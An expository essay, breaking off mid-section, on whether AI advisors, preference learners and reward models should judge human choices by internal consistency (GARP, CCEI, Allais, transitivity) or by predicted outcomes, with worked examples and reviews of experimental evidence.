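# Coherence and outcome benchmarks for AI systems that judge human choices

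## What it means to call a human choice a mistake

Every AI system that advises people, learns their preferences or scores answers on their behalf relies on some standard for when a person's choice counts as a mistake. Economists and psychologists have argued over that standard for decades, and two answers recur. Under a coherence benchmark, choices are mistaken when they break a rule of internal consistency, regardless of their consequences. Under an outcome benchmark, a choice is mistaken when it is predicted to leave the chooser worse off on some stated measure, such as money, health or later satisfaction.

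Coherence and outcome benchmarks can disagree about the same person. Suppose a dinner guest sees one apple left in the bowl and takes nothing, because she does not want to look greedy. At another dinner the bowl holds two apples, and she takes one. The example comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that the guest has broken a standard axiom, a rule that economists expect any rational set of choices to satisfy. Under this axiom, someone who once picked nothing when she could have had an apple may not later pick an apple when she could have had nothing. The guest's choices fail the coherence benchmark even though both evenings went as she wished.

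Suppose a gambler believes that a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.90 and tails with probability 0.10. He is offered a ticket for $8 that pays $10 on heads. He values the ticket at $9, so he buys it, and then he buys another. All his bets follow from the same two probabilities, which add up to one, and his choices satisfy the usual axioms. But each ticket is worth only $5, so he loses an average of $3 per ticket. (The probabilities come from a passage by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, which Dunwoody (2009) quotes in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*.) A coherence benchmark counts the guest's choice as a mistake but not the gambler's, while an outcome benchmark does the reverse.

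### Coherence, correspondence and goals

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence from correspondence to explain why researchers could not agree on whether people have good judgment. Dunwoody (2009) quotes his 1996 statement of the distinction in *Introduction to the special issue*. Coherence researchers ask whether a person's judgments are internally consistent, regardless of whether they are accurate. Correspondence researchers ask whether the judgments match the facts, and rarely examine whether the process behind them was rational. Hammond claimed that people tend to look incompetent when judged on coherence and well adapted when judged on correspondence. As an example, Dunwoody cites Adam and Reyna (2005), who asked experts to estimate the risks of sexually transmitted infections. The experts did well on some comparisons with the facts but made large coherence errors.

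Both criteria come from philosophical theories of truth. A belief is true under the correspondence theory if it fits the facts, and under the coherence theory if it fits the other beliefs. Dunwoody points out that philosophers have a third theory, pragmatism, which judges a belief by what it enables people to do. He argues that the study of decisions needs a matching third criterion, goal attainment, which is whether the decision brought the person closer to what they wanted.

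Choices, unlike beliefs, are hard to judge without this addition. One can check whether someone's preferences are circular, but there is no fact that a preference for pears over plums should match. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, describes how researchers who wanted to judge choices by their results then stretched the word "correspondence" to cover speed, economy of effort, biological fitness and successful dealings with others, until its meaning was unclear. He proposes replacing both of Hammond's terms with "rule-based" and "goal-based" rationality. An outcome benchmark tests goal-based rationality, and its designers have to specify the goal, since a choice that makes someone richer can also make them sicker.

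*How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, illustrates how judging beliefs by their coherence can differ from judging them by their outcomes. In its example, a denier puts a 99% probability on HIV not being the cause of AIDS, which would make antiretroviral drugs useless, and 1% on HIV being the cause. A believer puts 99.9% on HIV being the cause and 1% on it not being the cause. The denier's probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100%, while the believer's add up to 100.9%, which breaks an elementary rule of probability. Yet the believer would start a program to treat people with the drugs. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a belief similar to the denier's, and Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that some 330,000 people died because it did not start such a program in time.

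Incoherence still matters in this example. Baron notes, in another passage that Dunwoody quotes, that perfectly calibrated judgments, meaning probabilities that match how often things really happen, must also be coherent. The believer's two probabilities add up to 0.9 percentage points too much, so at least one of them is wrong, but the surplus doesn't show by how much. A consistency checker would find no error in the denier's probabilities, because they add up correctly.

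Defenders of the coherence view reply that decisions should not be judged by how things turn out. Arkes and colleagues quote three decision analysts, John Hammond (not the psychologist), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who call doing so "an erroneous view". They are right that outcomes depend partly on luck. A patient who picks the safer of two operations and dies during it has not chosen badly, and winning the lottery doesn't make it a good decision to spend the rent on a ticket. An outcome benchmark therefore has to use predictions based on what someone could have known when the choice was made, which makes its verdicts only as good as those predictions.

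### The rules that choices can break

Decision theorists start from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. Transitivity is the rule that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. A car buyer can have a reason for each choice and still break this rule, for example by picking B over A because B is faster, C over B because C is safer, and then A over C because A is prettier.

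The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with what they had at the start but less money. The person owns A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a small sum to get A back. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, contends that such arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of choice under risk. These arguments concern what could happen to someone who accepts every trade on offer, and we need evidence to tell whether it does happen to people.

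Someone who can compare every pair of options, and whose preferences are transitive, can rank a finite list of options from worst to best. A utility function represents this ranking by giving higher numbers to more preferred options. The numbers need not measure pleasure or welfare. Decision theorists use lotteries to record how strongly a person prefers one option to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three holidays, in which you rank Amsterdam lowest and Cardiff highest. If you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

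An outside observer can see people's choices but not their preferences. The economist Paul Samuelson therefore built his theory of demand on what people buy, as the encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference* recounts. Revealed preference is the practice of inferring preferences from choices. Laffont (2018), in *Revelation of Preferences*, gives the basic inference that if a rational consumer chooses a bundle of goods, she must prefer it to any bundle that costs less. The rule that the dinner guest broke is the simplest consistency test of this kind. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends the test to a series of purchases at different prices, and the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) scores how close a person comes to passing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

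Under the independence rule, if two gambles pay the same in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. The classic violation is the Allais paradox. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) presents the statistician Leonard Savage's version. One of a hundred tickets will be drawn, and each gamble assigns prizes to the tickets as follows:

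| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. On tickets 1 to 11, the two choices are identical. Under expected utility, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires that 0.11 × u($500,000) be greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u(nothing). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires that it be smaller, so no utility function is consistent with both preferences.

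Dominance, the least controversial of the three rules, forbids choosing a dominated option, which is one that is no better than another available option in any circumstance and worse in at least one. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and one charges more at every level of use, a household that signs with the more expensive supplier breaks the rule. Real tariffs are seldom so easy to compare, and Infante and colleagues note that consumers often fail to buy from the cheapest supplier when tariffs are complex. They accept "mistake" as a reasonable word for this because hardly anyone doubts that people would rather pay less for the same thing.

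Someone must decide what the options are before any of these rules can be applied. The guest contradicted herself if "an apple" is the same option at both dinners, but not if "the last apple" is a different option from "one of two apples". Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. This seems right, and it makes the coherence benchmark much less appealing, because the benchmark was supposed to work without the observer taking any view about what people ought to want. There is also the opposite danger that an observer who is willing to redescribe the options after every apparent contradiction will never find a real one.

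### How inconsistency came to count as error

Welfare economics traditionally aims to help people move up their own preference rankings, as *Rationality, preferences and utility theory* explains, and preference satisfaction is still the field's dominant criterion of welfare, according to *The econ within or the econ above*. The criterion works only if each person has one ranking to move up. Behavioral economists then showed that people's choices shift with details that seem irrelevant to their interests, such as which dish stands at the front of a cafeteria counter. Behavioral welfare economics, which recommends policy for people who choose inconsistently, kept the criterion by treating these shifts as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, information and self-control. Whether any such "true" preferences exist is in dispute. This was an easy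 step because many economists, as a review of Sen's work in The New York Review of Books remarks, already defined a rational person as one whose choices are consistent, and nothing more. It also made paternalism easier to accept, since steering people away from what they themselves would call an error sounds better than overruling them. Infante and colleagues conjecture that the idea of error also comes from how behavioral economists build models. They like to add terms for psychological influences to the standard model of a consistent chooser, which is a sensible way to predict behavior. They can then easily set the extra terms back to their standard values and call whatever changes "error", but the model's success at prediction doesn't support that label.

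### Detecting, locating and correcting

To "flag an error" can mean three different acts: detecting that something is wrong, identifying which choice is at fault, and correcting it. The axioms help mostly with detection. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, experimenters gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it, and asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers, although both groups could leave with exactly the same things. The experiment shows that the framing moved the valuations, but not that any one student was inconsistent, since the groups consisted of different students. If one student did give both figures, the inconsistency would be plain, but it would still be unclear whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

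The same goes for a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. This inconsistency doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake. We could use a health measure to decide, but then we would be judging the choice by its healthiness, not its consistency.

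Savage's first answers to the Allais problem were Gambles 1 and 4, which broke his own axioms. To decide which answer to give up, he asked himself whether he would sell an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and reported that he had corrected an error. This is an endorsed correction, one that the chooser makes or approves after being shown what is wrong with the choice. Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage's switch, but they see no reason to think it was the only right way to resolve the conflict. He had two conflicting preferences, added a third, and happened to trust the third more. Someone who felt surer of Gamble 4 could have given up Gamble 1 and been just as consistent.

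Detecting a mistake with an outcome benchmark also locates it, because the benchmark predicts harm from a particular choice. The same is true of dominance, where choosing the more expensive tariff is the mistake. Correcting the mistake is a separate step under either benchmark, since showing that a household overpays for electricity does not by itself entitle anyone to switch its supplier.

Some kinds of AI system make these acts more visible than others. An advisor, such as a chatbot that someone consults about a mortgage, can keep them visibly separate. It can point out that two of the user's answers conflict, ask which one to keep, and leave the decision to the user.

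A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their choices or comparisons, usually without discussing those choices with them. If its designers assume that people are clear-headed after lunch and distracted by hunger at five o'clock, the system will discount the Mars bars chosen at five and order apples. The system has then treated a choice as a mistake and corrected it, but the person sees only the delivery.

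A reward model can override human judgments without anyone noticing that they conflict or deciding which one is wrong. The model scores an AI system's outputs during training, and developers usually fit it to human comparisons between pairs of answers. It typically gives each answer a single number, so its scores cannot rank answer A above B, B above C, and C above A. If the people making the comparisons prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the scores must contradict at least one of those three judgments.

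## Testing choices against axioms

To test a person's choices against an axiom, the tester first records each choice the person made and the options they turned down. The tester then decides which options count as the same from one choice to the next, picks an axiom, and checks whether the choices can all satisfy it. For transitivity, the smallest contradiction is a cycle of three judgments, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the choices fail the test, the tester measures how badly they fail and considers whether a consistent person who sometimes makes mistakes could have produced the same failure. The check is arithmetic, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which options count as the same and allowing for mistakes.

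### Purchases at different prices

GARP tests whether someone's purchases at different prices could all come from maximizing one utility function. Suppose a shopper buys only tea and coffee. In week 1 tea costs $1 an ounce and coffee $2, and she buys 2 ounces of tea and 5 of coffee. In week 2 the prices are swapped, and she buys 5 ounces of tea and 2 of coffee.

| | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
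|---|---|---|
| 2 tea, 5 coffee | $12 (bought) | $9 |
| 5 tea, 2 coffee | $9 (not bought) | $12 (bought) |

In week 1 the shopper bought the coffee-heavy basket although the tea-heavy one cost $3 less, which reveals that she prefers the coffee-heavy basket. In week 2 she bought the tea-heavy basket although the coffee-heavy one cost less, which reveals the opposite preference. Turning down a basket that costs the same also reveals a preference, and these preferences can form chains. GARP requires that if a chain leads from basket X down to basket Y, then X did not cost less than Y when the person bought Y. The shopper breaks this rule in both weeks.

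GARP is more demanding than transitivity between pairs of items because it also relies on the rule that more is better. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* explains that a choice between two items involves no amounts, so it cannot show whether someone follows this rule. The shopper's $3 matters under GARP because she could have spent it on more tea or coffee.

Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, shows why this one axiom is enough. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a paper that proposes such tests for AI models, states the theorem as follows: a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function would have led the person to make all of them. (Under a concave function, extra amounts never add more utility than earlier ones did.) Someone who passes therefore cannot fail any other test of utility maximization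 on the same purchases. Many utility functions may fit those purchases, so passing doesn't reveal which one is the person's.

The theorem also provides a way to do the check. The tester looks for a utility level *u* for each purchase and a positive number λ, which represents how much an extra dollar was worth to the person at the time. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, with prices *p* and baskets *x*, these numbers must satisfy

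$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The right-hand side is λ times the difference in cost between the two baskets at the prices of purchase *t*. For the shopper that difference is $9 − $12 = −$3 in both weeks, so the inequalities become u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Each basket would need less utility than the other. Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

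GARP gives only a pass or a fail, while Afriat's CCEI measures how severe a failure is. The tester multiplies every budget by the same factor *e*, between 0 and 1, and counts a basket as passed over only if the reduced budget would still have covered it. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which the contradiction disappears. Each week the shopper spent $12 and passed over a $9 basket, so her CCEI is 9/12, or 0.75.

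Money pump indices instead measure how much money a trader could in principle extract from the person. A trader who bought each basket in the week it cost $9 and sold it to the shopper in the week she paid $12 would make $6.

The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. Suppose that in week 2 she had bought 4 ounces of each drink, a basket that costs $12 in both weeks. Her choices still violate GARP, because she could have afforded this basket in week 1 but chose the coffee-heavy one, which she then turned down in week 2 when it was $3 cheaper. But if we shrink the budgets by even a cent, she can no longer afford the new basket in week 1 and the violation disappears. Her CCEI is therefore 1, the same as a perfectly consistent shopper's, while a money pump index is $3. However, as Andrews warns, such indices can jump when purchases barely change. If she had bought 3.99 ounces of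 tea and 4.02 of coffee, the basket would have cost $12.03 in week 1, and the index would have fallen from $3 to zero.

### Choices between gambles

When the options are gambles, testers often check independence, the axiom that Savage broke when he first answered Allais's questions. A simpler version of the Allais pattern, the common-ratio form, uses two choices. The first is between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The second is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many people break independence by taking the certain $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

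Let the utility of winning nothing be zero. Under expected utility, taking the certain $3,000 requires

$$u(\$3{,}000) > 0.8\,u(\$4{,}000).$$

Taking the 20% chance of $4,000 requires

$$0.25\,u(\$3{,}000) < 0.20\,u(\$4{,}000).$$

Multiplying the second line by four gives u($3,000) < 0.8 u($4,000), which contradicts the first line. The chances of winning in the second pair of gambles are a quarter of those in the first, so the person effectively faces the original choice again with an added 75% risk of getting nothing whichever option they pick. Under independence, that shared risk should not change which option they prefer.

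Someone with this pattern can still rank all four gambles from best to worst without a cycle, so whether they have made a mistake depends on which axiom the tester picked. The same is true of purchases. Suppose a gambler can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains on Saturday and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. On Monday rain tickets cost 30 cents and dry tickets 60 cents, and he buys 20 rain tickets and 50 dry ones for $36. On Tuesday, with no new forecast, the prices have swapped, and he buys 500 rain tickets and 200 dry ones for $360. He passes GARP because the $36 he spent on Monday would not have bought Tuesday's tickets. But he bought more of the more expensive ticket both times. If he is averse to risk, Monday's purchase makes sense only if he thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, and Tuesday's only if he thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. Andrews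 describes a test by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that detects this kind of failure by checking whether a set of purchases fits a single set of beliefs and a single risk-averse utility function.

Polisson and Quah (2024) point out in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that economists can also compute a CCEI for expected utility alone. This narrower theory allows fewer utility functions, so a person's score can only stay the same or fall. A low score may then mean that the person's choices fit a different theory of choice under risk rather than that they chose carelessly.

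### Too few choices to catch anyone

People often pass a test of an axiom because it gives them too few choices to reveal a violation, which statisticians call low power. Three options make three pairs, which allow eight patterns of answers, and *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six that satisfy transitivity. Someone who flips a coin for every answer therefore passes 75% of the time. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish, uses this figure as its chance rate. In that study, 36 of 40 females (90%) chose transitively among three males, which is only 15 percentage points above chance.

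Adding options makes the test much harder to pass by luck. Random choices pass 37.5% of the time with four options, about 12% with five, and about once in ten million attempts with ten. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, male fruit flies' choices between females from ten inbred strains formed a complete ranking.

In tests of purchases, power depends on the prices as well as the number of purchases. If only the shopper's income changes, she cannot break GARP as long as she spends everything, because the smaller budget never covers the basket she bought with the larger one. The tea and coffee prices make a violation possible, but a shopper who picked a random point on each week's budget line would break GARP only one time in nine. Both points would have to fall in the third of the line where she buys the most of that week's more expensive drink.

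Researchers often simulate random shoppers to see whether a set of prices could expose a violation. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) shows how this can mislead them, using a consumer who alternates between two selves. The first self spends 98% of the budget on one good, the second spends 98% on another, and neither cares much for a third. If each self shops when the other's favorite costs a tenth of its usual price, the consumer's CCEI is about 0.2. If the second self instead shops when the third good is cheap, GARP holds, even though the consumer is equally divided in both cases. A simulation would not reveal this difference, because one set of prices is the other with the goods relabeled, and random shoppers would do equally well under either.

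### Slips that look like cycles

Asking more questions raises a test's power, but it also gives people more chances to make mistakes. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but picks the wrong option 10% of the time. Their answers to the three pairs will form a cycle 9% of the time. *Measurements of Rationality* tested transitivity with seven sets of three choices. Over seven separate sets, this person would produce at least one cycle 48% of the time, even though their preferences are transitive.

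Slips alone can produce more cycles in one direction than in the other, so a lopsided pattern is not by itself evidence of real intransitivity. For the person just described, the cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A takes one slip and happens 8.1% of the time. The opposite cycle takes two slips and happens 0.9% of the time. A group of people who share that ranking would therefore show nine times as many cycles in one direction as in the other.

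The tester can estimate the error rate by asking each question twice. Someone who errs 10% of the time will contradict their own earlier answer 18% of the time. The tester can then work out how many cycles to expect from errors alone. Studies that consider error have reached different results. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) analyzed choices between lotteries using an error model and concluded that they could keep the assumption of transitive preferences. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries to elicit cycles, and report cycles that remained after they had considered explanations based on random but transitive choice.

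Butler and Pogrebna took their lotteries from a mathematical paradox in which gambles tend to beat one another in a circle. For example, gamble X pays $15, $15 or $3 with equal probability, gamble Y always pays $10, and gamble Z pays $27, $5 or $5 with equal probability. X pays more than Y two times out of three, and Y pays more than Z two times out of three. But Z pays more than X five times out of nine, if the draws are independent. Someone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, even without making any mistakes.

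Tests of purchases have no equally natural way to allow for noise. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 as a cutoff for the CCEI, by analogy with statistical significance and, as Echenique recounts, for "sentimental reasons". Varian acknowledged that the number had no real basis. Cherchye and colleagues, whose approach Echenique also describes, reverse the burden of proof by assuming that the person chose at random and asking whether the purchases are consistent enough to rule this out. When someone has few recorded purchases, the evidence will rarely be strong enough to reject either starting assumption, consistency or random choice, so the person keeps whichever label the tester began with.

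### Why the CCEI is not a measure of waste

Many economists interpret a CCEI of 0.75 to mean that a person wasted a quarter of their income. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024), for example, describes the index in terms of the percentage of the budget wasted in each period. The tea and coffee shopper seems to fit this interpretation, since she would have spent $18 instead of $24, or 25% less, if she had bought each basket in the week when it was cheaper.

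Echenique shows that the match is a coincidence. In his example, a consumer spends $1 on each of two occasions. The first time she passes over a basket that costs 50 cents, and the second time one that costs 80 cents. Her CCEI is 0.8, because cutting the budgets by 20% is enough to remove one of the comparisons and break the cycle. But swapping the two baskets would have saved her 35%, since she would have spent $1.30 instead of $2. The index depends on the smallest budget cut that removes the contradiction, so the larger loss doesn't affect it.

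Polisson and Quah defend the index with a narrower interpretation. For the tea and coffee shopper, it means that under any well-behaved utility function, she could have achieved the same utility for about 25% less in at least one week. It also means that under some such function, she could not have saved much more than that in either week. They would not count the $6 from swapping the baskets as a saving, because people may have reasons for their timing. For example, a family may want more food during a festival even though food costs more then.

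Echenique accepts this interpretation and wishes applied researchers would use it. It is right but of limited use to an advisor. The index does not measure how much of her total spending the shopper wastes, so it would not support a message from a budgeting app that "you waste 25% of your money".

The index is also a poor way to compare people. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who have the same two conflicting selves. Over ten purchases, Alice follows one self nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. In another example, the two selves' tastes grow further apart while the CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.50, so the person with less stable preferences gets the better score. Echenique prefers money pump indices for testing because they are measured in money, but he concedes that the second example is a problem for them too. He recommends that researchers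 report several measures.

### When are two options the same?

A guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two, but takes nothing when only one is left, violates Property Alpha, the axiom that someone who picks an option from a large set must also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Arkes and colleagues point out that she could be following a consistent strategy, such as taking the last item only when everyone else has had one. A tester who records only "took an apple" and "took nothing" leaves out the fact that explains her behavior, which is that the apple she declined was the last one. A preference learner that logs choices the same way will make the same mistake, and more data in that format will not correct it.

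*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) describes a model in which an animal must choose in a cycle to have the best chance of surviving the winter. The animal burns one unit of energy per period and gains two each time it finds food. It can store at most 40 units and starves when it reaches zero. According to Arkes and colleagues, the animal can forage in three places. At A it finds food with probability 0.50 and faces no predators. At B the probability is 0.55 and at C it is 0.75, but both carry a very small risk of death from a predator.

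At A the animal gains on average as much energy as it burns, so a run of bad luck can kill it. If the only alternative is B, where it gains a tenth of a unit per period on average, it has to build up reserves long before it needs them, so it should choose B over A whenever its reserves are at 38 or below. If the alternative is C, where it gains half a unit per period, it can stay safely at A for longer, because C will refill its reserves quickly if they run low. It should choose C over B. So with reserves between 15 and 38, the animal should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. If it made its choices transitive, it would be less likely to survive.

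The animal in the model should choose in a cycle even if its reserves are the same at every choice, because the alternative that it can fall back on later changes. Differences in hunger do explain some other cycles. A person who wants lamb before dinner and coffee after it has not changed their mind about lamb. In experiments with starlings, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, found that apparently irrational choices can result from differences in the birds' state between treatments.

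A defender of transitivity can therefore reply that the tester has described the options badly. Choosing A with B to fall back on is different from choosing A with C to fall back on, because the two have different prospects. Once the descriptions include the fallback, the cycle disappears. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about later research of this kind, likewise argues that preferring A to B when more B is likely to be available later does not mean preferring A to B in all circumstances. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives a human parallel. A small developer who renovates one house at a time may prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, yet do best to buy A when house C is also for sale, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

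The reply works for the guest and the animal, but anyone else could use it equally well. The tea and coffee shopper could claim that coffee in week 1 is a different good from coffee in week 2. The person with the common-ratio pattern could claim that winning nothing after turning down a certain $3,000 feels worse than simply winning nothing. Someone with a plain cycle between three cars could claim that "B when A is the alternative" is a different option from "B when C is the alternative". If the tester accepts every such claim, no option appears in two choices, so no set of choices can violate the axiom.

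Only some of these claims are plausible. To help tell which, a tester can fix the descriptions before looking at the choices and check what else a distinction predicts. If the guest cares about looking greedy, she should also leave the last slice of cake, and she should take the last apple when she is alone. If the car buyer's distinction explains only the three choices it was meant to make consistent, the tester can reasonably ignore it. These checks make the test usable, but Sen's point still holds, because the tester has to decide that manners are a reason to treat two apples differently and that the day of the week usually isn't.

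### Which choice was the mistake?

If the tester has done all this well and the violation stands, the tester faces the same problem as Savage, since the clash alone doesn't show which choice to give up. If the tea and coffee shopper likes the coffee-heavy basket at least as much as the other, she overpaid in week 2, when she could have bought it for $9. If she likes the tea-heavy basket at least as much, she overpaid in week 1. At least one of these must be true, so she made an inefficient purchase whatever her tastes are. But both cases fit the same prices and quantities, so a tester who knows only those can't tell which case applies.

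Alice made nine purchases that agree with one another and one that doesn't. Calling the odd one the mistake because it is outnumbered assumes that people get things right more often than they get them wrong. A smoker who buys cigarettes on nine days and nicotine patches on the tenth has the same pattern of purchases, and few people would conclude that the patches were the mistake. To tell which purchase was the mistake, we would have to know something about smoking or ask the smoker.

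## Whether breaking an axiom predicts harm

A coherence test doesn't show which of the tea and coffee shopper's purchases was the mistake, but it could still help predict harm if people who break axioms also tend to lose money, have worse health or make less accurate judgments. The violation might itself cause the harm, as when a trader takes money from someone with cyclic preferences, or it might be a symptom of something else, such as weak arithmetic, that causes harm elsewhere. An advisor needs to know which, because making someone's choices consistent removes the harm in the first case but may have no effect on it in the second.

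### The search for money pumps

Arkes and colleagues searched the research on several axioms for evidence that breaking them harms people. For transitivity, they found 107 articles using terms such as "money pump" and "Dutch book" (a set of bets that loses money whatever happens). None of the articles showed a real person being repeatedly exploited because of cyclic choices.

They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how the experimenter asks. Only four of these tested whether the reversals left people worse off. None of 200 publications on the rule that the dinner guest broke showed that breaking it left anyone worse off. On framing, where people respond differently to the same facts worded as gains or as losses, the closest evidence they found was a group of negotiation experiments, some of which counted toward business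 students' grades. In these, describing the stakes as losses usually led to fewer deals but could also lead to higher combined profits.

To check for evidence that Arkes and two colleagues had missed, one of the three asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list in 2011 for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, by Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), people placed bets that broke the rule that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. The bets were hypothetical, although Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar result with real payoffs in 1983.

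Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or they may have tested for it, found none and struggled to publish the result. This caveat matters a great deal for preference reversals, because the 1,032 articles that did not test for harm support neither side. Arkes and colleagues also don't list "revealed preference" or "GARP" among their search terms, so their searches were not designed to find research that compares people's CCEI with their wealth.

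### Exploiting people in the laboratory

The four studies that tested for costs used arbitrage, which means profiting from the difference between two prices for the same thing. An experimenter can do this with a well-known pair of bets from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. The safe bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

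Suppose someone with this pattern prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $5, lets her swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safe bet back for $3. She now has no bets and $2 less than she started with.

People mostly stopped reversing their preferences once experimenters used arbitrage to exploit the reversals. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds of arbitrage, and was below 5% after the ninth. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds. In one group studied by Chu and Chu (1990), the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found that arbitrage did not make reversals less common, but it cut the average cost of each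 reversal by 39%.

Arkes and colleagues fairly conclude from these experiments that people quickly learn to avoid costly reversals, but the reversals cost participants money until they learned. Participants also had unusually clear feedback, because they could watch the experimenter take their money. Results are less consistent when nobody exploits the reversals. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline in reversals over six contests between bets for real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, and they attributed this result to a feature of their procedure.

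People rarely get nine rounds of practice at an important decision. The economist George Loewenstein argues that many high-stakes choices, especially medical ones, happen only once (cited in Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016, *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*). Someone choosing a mortgage may not learn for years, if ever, that another lender's offer was better. The arbitrage experiments therefore give little reason to expect people to correct such choices on their own.

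### Inconsistent people who earned more

In an experiment by Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011), described by Arkes and colleagues, people who violated time consistency and expected utility theory earned more on average than those who did not. The researchers gave 72 problems to more than 800 people and measured in three ways whether their preferences stayed consistent over time. The difference in earnings remained after they controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success in school.

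Suppose an experimenter repeatedly offers a choice between $10 today and $15 in a month. Always taking the $10 is perfectly consistent but earns the least possible. A person who waits half the time, for no particular reason, earns more despite being inconsistent.

This result is evidence against the assumption that consistent people reliably earn more, because people can consistently pursue something other than the largest payoff. The person who always took the $10 may have needed the money that day, so the result doesn't show that inconsistency made anyone better off by their own standards.

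### Consistent beliefs that are wrong

Berg and two colleagues tested whether people with consistent beliefs also have more accurate ones. One of the three, Gigerenzer, also coauthored the review by Arkes and colleagues. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, an interviewer for Berg's study approached men who looked at least 40 and offered them $3 or a Swiss chocolate bar to answer questions about prostate cancer. Of the 133 who took part, 123 were economists.

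To measure accuracy, the interviewer asked for the chance that an American man is diagnosed with prostate cancer during his life, and the chance that he dies of it. The published estimates were 17.7% and 2.8%. To measure consistency, the interviewer told the men that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive on their first PSA test, a blood test used to screen for the disease, and that 2.5% have cancer at the time. The men then estimated the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer, written P(C|+), and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive, written P(+|C). Bayes' rule, which links such probabilities, requires that

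$$\frac{P(C|+)}{P(+|C)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(+)} = \frac{2.5\%}{5\%} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The published estimates, 34% and 68%, satisfy this rule. So do 5% and 10%, which are far too low.

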